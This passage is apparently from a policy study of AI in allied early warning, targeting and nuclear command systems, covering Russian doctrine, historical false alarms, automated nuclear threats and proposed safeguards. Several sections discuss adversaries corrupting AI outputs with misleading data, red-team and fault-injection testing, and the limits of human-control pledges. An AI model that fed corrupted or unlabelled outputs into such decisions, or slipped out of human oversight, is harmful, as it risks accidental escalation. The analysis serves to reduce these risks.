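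If Miles is right, Soviet officers stayed calm because they had NATO's script, a spy in its headquarters and its test signals. An alliance that moves its planning onto a better-protected AI platform will keep more secrets, which it needs to do in a war, but its opponent will have less evidence that an exercise is only an exercise. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI assets in a "black box" that adversaries cannot explain. That may help deter an attack, but it will hardly help an opponent trying to tell an exercise from a real mobilisation.

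### Russian doctrine on blocs

Since November 2024, Russia has officially treated aggression by any member of an alliance as aggression "by this coalition (bloc, alliance) as a whole", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). If a non-nuclear state attacks with the "participation or support" of a nuclear state, Russia considers it a joint attack. Russia also directs its nuclear deterrence at countries that lend territory, airspace or resources for aggression against it, which could include the hosts of allied radars and air bases.

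These clauses determine whom Russia would hold responsible. They don't by themselves permit the use of nuclear weapons, because the conditions for that are in a separate part of the document. A conventional attack, for example, meets those conditions only if it creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. A Polish radar track that helps Ukraine shoot down a missile falls far short of that.

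But two of the other conditions for Russian nuclear use could matter in a war with an integrated alliance. One is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The other is reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed the Russian border. Neither requires Russia to establish which ally gave the order or whether the weapons are nuclear. If one ally's drone finds a target, an officer from another approves the strike and a third ally's battery fires, Moscow could hold all three responsible, along with allies that had objected.

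The document does not define "support" or mention AI, and it lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among the principles of Russian deterrence. Moscow might therefore decide whether sharing an AI model or a targeting platform counts as support based on what suits it at the time.

Outside analysts read the clauses mainly as a threat. The Belfer Center calls the clause on joint attacks a key innovation and says President Vladimir Putin meant it to dissuade the West from giving Ukraine military help. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish research institute PISM also interprets the clauses as intimidation and does not think the doctrine makes nuclear use in the current war more likely. The record so far supports these analysts. Nuclear-armed states were supporting Ukraine when it struck Russia's bomber bases, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

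Even so, the text binds every Russian body involved in nuclear deterrence, and it lists large exercises near Russia's borders among the military risks it is meant to counter. A Russian officer interpreting a sudden burst of allied activity has official grounds for treating it as a single coordinated act.

### A drone attack on the Baltic region

The Atlantic Council also examined whether AI itself makes an attack more escalatory in its March 2026 study. At a closed workshop in Washington, policy experts and scholars compared seven possible responses to a hypothetical fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones.

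Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming the drones, tended to come first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The participants regarded economic sanctions as a slower tool. A nuclear weapon designed to produce a strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics, came last. The participants thought it was the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that using it over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

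The study concludes that using AI in an attack does not lower the nuclear threshold, and that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and whether people die. Participants considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. The conclusion is plausible, since a government that has lost an air base will probably care more about the base than about the drones' software.

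According to the study, however, AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, because leaders have less time, may rely on outputs that an enemy has corrupted, and find it harder to judge who attacked and why. So AI may leave the threshold unchanged but make it easier to cross by mistake.

The workshop is weak evidence about an opponent's reactions. Its participants were considering how NATO should respond, and Russian or Chinese officers might rank the same options differently. No second group faced the same attack by drones without AI, so the workshop can't isolate AI's effect. The ranking is also hard to interpret, because the study says that participants ordered the responses by how escalatory they seemed but describes the first ones as the most preferred. Finally, the experts had plenty of time and faced no consequences for their choices.

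Two sides could badly misread each other over a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. The study cites experts, some of them Russian, who regard such a pulse as electronic or information warfare that need not follow the usual rules for nuclear weapons. An opponent that held this view might expect a limited reply to an act that workshop participants considered the most escalatory on the list.

### Attacks on the network

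An opponent that fears a fast, well-connected alliance has a reason to attack its connections. The Atlantic Council's experts thought an adversary would most likely attack allied AI by blinding surveillance sensors. They also expected it to confuse the software with misleading data, damage undersea cables and spy on suppliers' laboratories.

Some of these attacks may look restrained to the attacker, because jamming a satellite link kills nobody and the link can work again afterwards. But the allies would lose part of their shared picture during a crisis and would have to ask what the opponent was trying to hide. They might not know whether an attack or a fault had caused the loss.

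Sharing a platform makes an attack on the allies' networks more tempting. Suppose an opponent has a 30% chance of disabling any one network. If five allies run separate networks, and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the opponent has about a 1 in 400 chance of disabling all five. If they all depend on one platform, the chance is 30%. Pooling sensors makes an attack less tempting, because an ally that loses one radar can still see what the others see. However, if all the sensor data passes through the same software or cables, the whole alliance becomes easier to blind at once.

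An opponent may attack the platform that sends targets to allied missile batteries only to slow it down. But the attack would also degrade the information that NATO's supreme commander uses for his nuclear duties. Because conventional and nuclear functions are entangled in this way, allied commanders could reasonably fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Russia appears to have the same fear about its own systems, since its doctrine treats attacks on infrastructure needed for its nuclear response as a possible reason for nuclear use.

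### Automatic threats

An opponent can also cope with a faster alliance by automating its own response. The Soviet Union partly did this with a system known as Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level officer. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leaders.

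In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) are more worried that a state could automate nuclear threats to get its way. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation could make the threat more believable by removing the moment when a sane leader would back down.

In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and members of the public considered a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

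The answers are unusual and useful because they come from legislators, who might debate such a decision in reality. But legislators who agree to back down in a survey face no consequences. In a real crisis, a British government would also hear from Estonia, Washington and its own generals, and would have to work out whether Russia had automated anything or was bluffing. The experiment measured how the targets of a threat react, so it can't show whether any government would risk making such a threat.

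If automated threats do work, governments have an incentive to build a system that is very dangerous when it makes a mistake. In the earlier example, one sensor chain had about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm during a 30-day crisis. An officer can dismiss such an alarm, as Petrov did, but a fully automatic system would launch. Requiring a second condition would help. Perimeter, for example, also checked whether it could still reach the leadership. But an allied attack on Russian communications could meet that condition in a purely conventional war, and a single false alarm would then be enough to cause a launch. The allies might not know that the system existed, and even if they did, they would have trouble knowing what would trigger it.

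### When better information encourages restraint

Integration could also reassure an opponent, because allies that know what is happening have less need to take precautions that could alarm it. After a missile landed in Przewodów in 2022, radar tracks helped allied leaders conclude that Russia had probably not fired it. NATO did not mobilise, so Russia had no mobilisation to interpret. An alliance that can confirm within minutes that a warning is false can likewise leave its bombers where they are.

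Perroots's case complicates this argument. He showed restraint partly because he didn't have the most alarming information. The NSA's report about preparations for immediate nuclear use came out four weeks after he gave his advice, and the fusion centre serving American forces in Germany was not on the electronic distribution list for such intelligence. Perroots later had that changed. A modern shared picture might have given him both reports on the same morning. Reflecting on what he had later learned, he wrote, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

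American intelligence officials who commented on Perroots's memorandum had the same concern. In their summary, he feared that another officer in his place, even one with better intelligence, might recommend a precautionary alert unless Washington also supplied a timely assessment of Soviet intentions.

Soviet commanders might have armed the 108 fighter-bombers because they were planning an attack or because they feared one, and more data about the aircraft would not have settled which. Perroots needed insight into Soviet fears, which an ally had. Gordievsky was secretly working for British intelligence in 1983 and had told his handlers about the growing paranoia in Moscow.

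Britain tried to pass the warning on through its ambassador in Washington, who raised the danger with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence bureau responded with a sceptical account intended to discourage the British. Some Americans suspected Britain of using the episode to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. After American analysts finished their own estimate, the State Department asked for a version to share with NATO. According to Jones and colleagues, that version left out Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it, so the allies who had taken part in the exercise could not learn from the document how Soviet forces had responded.

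## Design rules and agreements that limit the risk

If a simple rule had required every country that takes part in an exercise to receive the report on the opponent's response, NATO's members would have learned how Soviet forces reacted to Able Archer. Many other faults in connected systems have remedies that are almost as simple, but each has drawbacks, and allies have little experience of using them together.

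### Checks inside the shared system

Most of the evidence for the technical measures below comes from American incidents, so it is a weaker guide to how the measures would work among several countries.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels showing which sensor and program produced a report | Double counting; mistaking one model's outputs for independent reports | Some exposure of secret sensors | In 1962 NORAD attributed a report to the wrong radar and trusted it too much |
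| Display of disagreement between allies' systems | A fused track that hides the sensors that detected nothing | A more crowded screen | Mismatched numbers made officers suspicious in June 1980 |
| Separately built models for confirmation | Shared blind spots and bad updates | Duplicate development; more single alarms to investigate | In tests of language models, the most different pairs had about half as much shared failure as the most similar |
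| Barrier between conventional platforms and NC3 | AI summaries that end up in nuclear assessments | Loss of useful context | None public |
| Quick disconnection | A fault that spreads to every headquarters | Loss of data while disconnected | NORAD got rid of the false displays of 1980 by switching computers |
| Rehearsed work without AI | Fading skills and too much trust in good software | Staff time | Officers ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors |

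Labels help only if the fusion software acts on them. Allies could agree that an unlabelled report should not increase confidence in a warning already on the screen. In the running example, a second, unlabelled alarm would then leave the estimated chance of attack at 1%, even if it came from an independent sensor and should have raised the estimate to 91%. The rule would therefore discard some useful evidence, but it would give every ally a reason to label its reports.

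When sensor chains disagree, the display should include those that detected nothing. It might show that two of five chains reported a missile, that both used the same classifier, that two others were working and detected nothing, and that the fifth was off. Officers need to know that the fifth was off because the lack of a detection from it is not evidence against an attack.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority. Participants also suggested air gaps, which leave no data connection between a system that runs AI and the systems around it. They worried that analyses made for conventional forces would be used for purposes they were not designed for.

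An air gap keeps software from moving data between conventional and nuclear systems, but an officer can still carry a printout from one to the other. NATO's supreme commander has to use information from both, because he has conventional and nuclear duties. Allies therefore also need a rule for people. For instance, they could bar anybody assessing a nuclear attack from relying on a conventional platform's label without checking the sensor data behind it. Banning all conventional information would go too far. During the false alarm at Thule in 1960, according to the popular account, it helped to know that Khrushchev was in New York, which no warning radar could have shown.

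Allies should be able to disconnect a faulty model without losing data from the sensors that feed it. If one switch controls both, a government that disconnects a partner's classifier because it distrusts the model also loses the partner's satellite data, which might have shown that an alarm was false. Each headquarters could also keep the previous version of a shared model ready, so it can undo an update within minutes.

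People at the workshop also worried that staff who rely on AI would lose their skills and panic if it failed. A headquarters could have staff work one shift in twenty without AI, without notice, while a second team in another room keeps the software running in case of a real attack. Commanders could then compare the two teams' assessments to see how much the software helps.

### A joint test

The workshop participants knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a framework with tests for three kinds of failure:

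- **False outputs.** Testers would measure how often a model confidently produces false content, under realistic conditions and with data like the data it would handle in service, some of it secret.
- **Over-reliance.** They would watch operators use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure.
- **Security.** A "red team" would attack the system and observe how both the software and its operators respond.

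Several Pentagon offices, STRATCOM and the agency responsible for American warheads would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. This would put AI specialists and nuclear commanders in the same process, but STRATCOM would be helping to examine systems it wants to use. The proposal also sets no passing thresholds and gives allies no role, although General Cotton listed faster data-sharing with allies among the benefits of AI when he led STRATCOM.

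An allied version could add a test team led by a country that did not supply the software. The team would replay historical false alarms and deliberately break or corrupt one part of the system to see what else goes wrong (fault injection).

| Case | What the team does | Result the allies want |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Feeds in radar echoes from the rising moon | The software reports an unknown object, not a missile |
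| NORAD, 1979 | Puts a simulated attack on every headquarters' screen | Officers establish that no sensor has detected a launch |
| NORAD, June 1980, made harder | Sends every headquarters the same plausible false number of missiles | Officers ask for the sensor data even though all the screens agree |
| Double counting | Sends an ally's own track back to it under a new number | Confidence in the track does not rise |
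| Bad update | Installs a faulty version of the shared classifier | A separately built model disagrees, and headquarters restore the old version |
| Real attack | Simulates a launch while one ally's radar is off | The other sensors detect it in time |

The last case tests whether the software detects an attack, because software can pass all the others by never reporting a missile. The team therefore has to publish its results for false alarms and missed attacks together.

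The team should measure time to correction from the first false label until the last ally has removed that label and all software outputs based on it. A reasonable limit for passing the test would be 8.5 minutes, the time between detection and the last possible order in the illustrative 12-minute attack.

Old recordings of alarms could also provide a large sample. If recordings survive for all 999 alarms that NORAD investigated between 1977 and 1983, and new software correctly dismisses every one, the allies could be 95% confident that the software would be wrong about fewer than 1 in 300 alarms of the same kind.

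Fault injection helps allies find shared faults that they could otherwise wait decades to discover. Engineers can break a relay station, a map database and a classifier one at a time, and see whether two supposedly separate warning chains both raise the alarm. The allies can use the results to list what the chains share, but not to estimate how often each fault will occur, because the engineers choose what to break.

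Tests that replay past false alarms can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent, as NORAD found in 1979 when its simulated attack reached live screens. The allies would need to run them on computers with no connection to the real warning network. They would also have to disguise the incident, since an officer who recognised the false alarm caused by the moon rising over Norway would already know there was no attack.

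### Rules for people

Allies could require an officer from a second country to confirm a warning before anyone treats it as an attack. Suppose two warning chains share 10% of their false alarms, so when both sound an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only 9%. A careful officer from another ally then examines the sensor data and, as in the earlier example, approves 95% of correct warnings and 20% of wrong ones. If the officer approves the warning, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 32%. Eliminating the shared faults would have raised it to 91%, so a second officer helps, but much less than making the systems independent.

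The officer would also reject or delay 5% of real warnings, so the allies should exempt missile defence and apply the rule only before raising nuclear readiness.

The officer who confirms a warning for the second country must see the sensor data before the AI system's label, or the confirmation will not be an independent check. The second country should also have its own reason to be careful, such as being within range of the opponent's retaliation, though fear could also push its officer towards approving a doubtful warning.

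Allies need to protect consultation time from their planners as well as from the opponent. In the 12-minute example, where faster software gained four minutes, they could reserve three of those minutes for consultation and new sensor reports, and forbid planners to move the deadline earlier. If a missile needs only five or six minutes to reach Seoul or Warsaw, there is no time to reserve, so allies have to consult beforehand. For instance, they could agree that a single alarm will never be enough to put nuclear forces on alert.

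Allies should share warnings automatically, but each government should have to order its own forces onto alert. Otherwise, a shared warning could put all their forces on alert at once, which would feed the loop of alerts that Bracken described. Perroots's advice in 1983, to watch the Soviet alert without matching it, is the best historical support for this rule. The drawback is that aircraft waiting for a government's order may still be at their bases when missiles arrive. Sheltering troops and readying air defences could remain automatic.

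### Notices, hotlines and shared data

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach Russia's radar operators. The rocket was larger than earlier ones and looked on radar like a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before Russian officers concluded that the object was heading away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how close this came to disaster.

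Norway gave the notice that a notification system would have required, but the message got lost on the Russian side. A better system would count a notice as delivered only when the officer on shift at the warning centre acknowledges it. The notice should include the launch site, time and planned path so that operators can compare them with their radar track. This comparison also limits the risk that a state could disguise an attack as an announced test, because a missile that left the planned path would still set off the alarm.

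A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missiles. It did not cover the Norwegian research rocket that triggered a Russian alert in 1995. Alliances create more such gaps because an opponent has to interpret launches by several countries, which may belong to different notification agreements or none. An ally could close some of these gaps by sending every launch notice to both its partners and the opponent in the same machine-readable format.

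In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share live data on launches that their countries' sensors detected. The governments argued about taxes and liability, relations deteriorated, and the centre never opened. They had tried out the idea around New Year 2000, when Russian officers sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado in case the change of date confused warning computers. The trial suggests that officers from both countries can share warning data, at least for a few weeks when both governments want it to succeed.

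Whether such a centre would calm a crisis depends on what it shares. A government that had launched a surprise attack would deny it, so a denial is almost worthless as evidence. Sensor tracks are better evidence because the other side can check them against its own. An allied centre should therefore send tracks as well as the labels an AI model gives them. The United States would also need allies' permission to share tracks from their radars, and some might refuse because the data would reveal what those radars can see.

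Hotlines are relatively cheap, but they only help if the other side answers. Milley could not reach his Russian counterpart on the night of the Przewodów explosion. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement already requires each side to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the White House did not specify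 when the AI channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

A false label on an allied warning display would be an obvious thing to explain over the channel, but the channel connects only Washington and Beijing. If the error began with a Japanese or South Korean classifier, American officers would have to ask Tokyo or Seoul what had happened before they could explain it to Beijing. Allies could agree now on who would supply that information and what Washington could disclose.

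### What governments have promised

The best-known pledges concern human control over nuclear weapons. Depending on its wording, such a pledge can cover the decision to launch but leave out everything that led a leader to it.

| Commitment | Key words | Status |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom and United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement in a working paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference |
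| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Statement of policy in American law |
| China and United States, 16 November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| UN resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Resolution that does not legally bind states |
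| Trump and Xi, 19 November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Understanding, in an American minister's words |
| Nuclear ban treaty members, 4 December 2026 | Warning about AI in nuclear command and "early warning systems" | Declaration by 75 states that have renounced nuclear weapons |

Suppose a non-nuclear ally's classifier mislabels a satellite as a missile. The label appears on a shared display, an American officer passes it on, and the president orders retaliation. This would comply with the US-Chinese statement of 2024, because a human made the decision, and with the American law, because humans carried it out.

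The 2022 wording is stronger because it covers actions that inform the decision, and a warning label helps inform it. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that states have not fully spelled out which actions count as critical. An officer forwarding the label might count as enough human involvement. The statement also covers only three countries, and the ally that owns the classifier is not one of them.

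UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers whole nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It could therefore apply to warning software inside NC3, but it does not clearly apply to a conventional platform such as Maven that informs the same commanders. The resolution also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put human control into practice.

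The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it, so the other three abstained. France and Britain voted against a text that cites their own pledge, possibly in part because the resolution demands more than the pledge does.

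The understanding of November 2026 is broader in one respect, because it covers conventional operations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview. China's news agency said more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Even on Bessent's version, a single officer could satisfy it by approving a strike after a glance at a red symbol.

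Existing rules and agreements are weakest on targeting software. Su and colleagues note that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain expects human involvement to vary with the circumstances. A strike that unintentionally destroys a nuclear launcher would fall under these looser conventional standards, although the opponent might well treat it as a nuclear matter.

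Wider diplomacy has not filled the gaps. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without a consensus (*U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In June, states met in Geneva for the first UN gathering on military AI, but it was only an informal exchange (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The nuclear ban treaty's members named early warning in December, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (The Straits Times, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*). India told the UN in October that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). That adds another government to the pledge, but the pledge still covers only the decision to use the weapons.

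In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) proposes that the five nuclear states recognised by the NPT suspend the integration of high-risk models into NC3. A scoring system would identify these models by properties such as unreliability and opacity. Scoring is sensible because a list of banned models would be out of date within months. But a suspension limited to NC3 would not cover the language models in Maven.

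### Verification and advantage

Critics can object that nobody could verify limits on software. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect which classifiers a military uses, and an engineer could reinstall a forbidden program after inspectors left. Governments also disagree about what to verify. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" as inappropriate, according to Su and colleagues.

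The difficulty of verifying compliance is a good argument against a treaty that bans AI from warning systems. It applies much less to allies, who can inspect a platform they own together and watch one another's officers use it in a joint test. With an opponent, governments can start by agreeing on conduct they can observe, such as sending launch notices and answering the hotline. Many of the other measures need no verification. For example, a country that labels its data properly has fewer false alarms, even if its opponent does nothing.

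The other common objection is that limits give away an advantage. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. The commander of American nuclear forces had told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). An ally that requires a second model, a second officer and three minutes of consultation will be slower than an opponent that does not.

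Slower nuclear retaliation matters little to a country whose submarines would survive an attack. The workshop participants also pointed out that leaders can gain decision time in ways that may be less risky than AI, and recommended comparing the alternatives first. The danger of a country acting on its own false alarm is the same whether or not China has automated its warning system.

The objection is stronger for transparency, because allies that publish a classifier's error rates may show an opponent which missiles it tends to miss. They could share the full test results among themselves and tell the opponent only that the tests took place and what rules their officers follow.

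Limits on targeting also reduce military effectiveness, but the reduction may be smaller than it seems. In the earlier example, 30 strikes on launchers that one classifier had labeled conventional had a 65% chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher. Suppose the allies strike only if a second, equally accurate classifier also labels the launcher conventional. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the chance falls to about 9%, and the allies lose about a tenth of their legitimate targets, as the number of conventional launchers on the list falls from 72 to 65. The second classifier would not help with dual-capable missiles like the DF-26, so the allies would still have to decide whether striking those justifies the risk.
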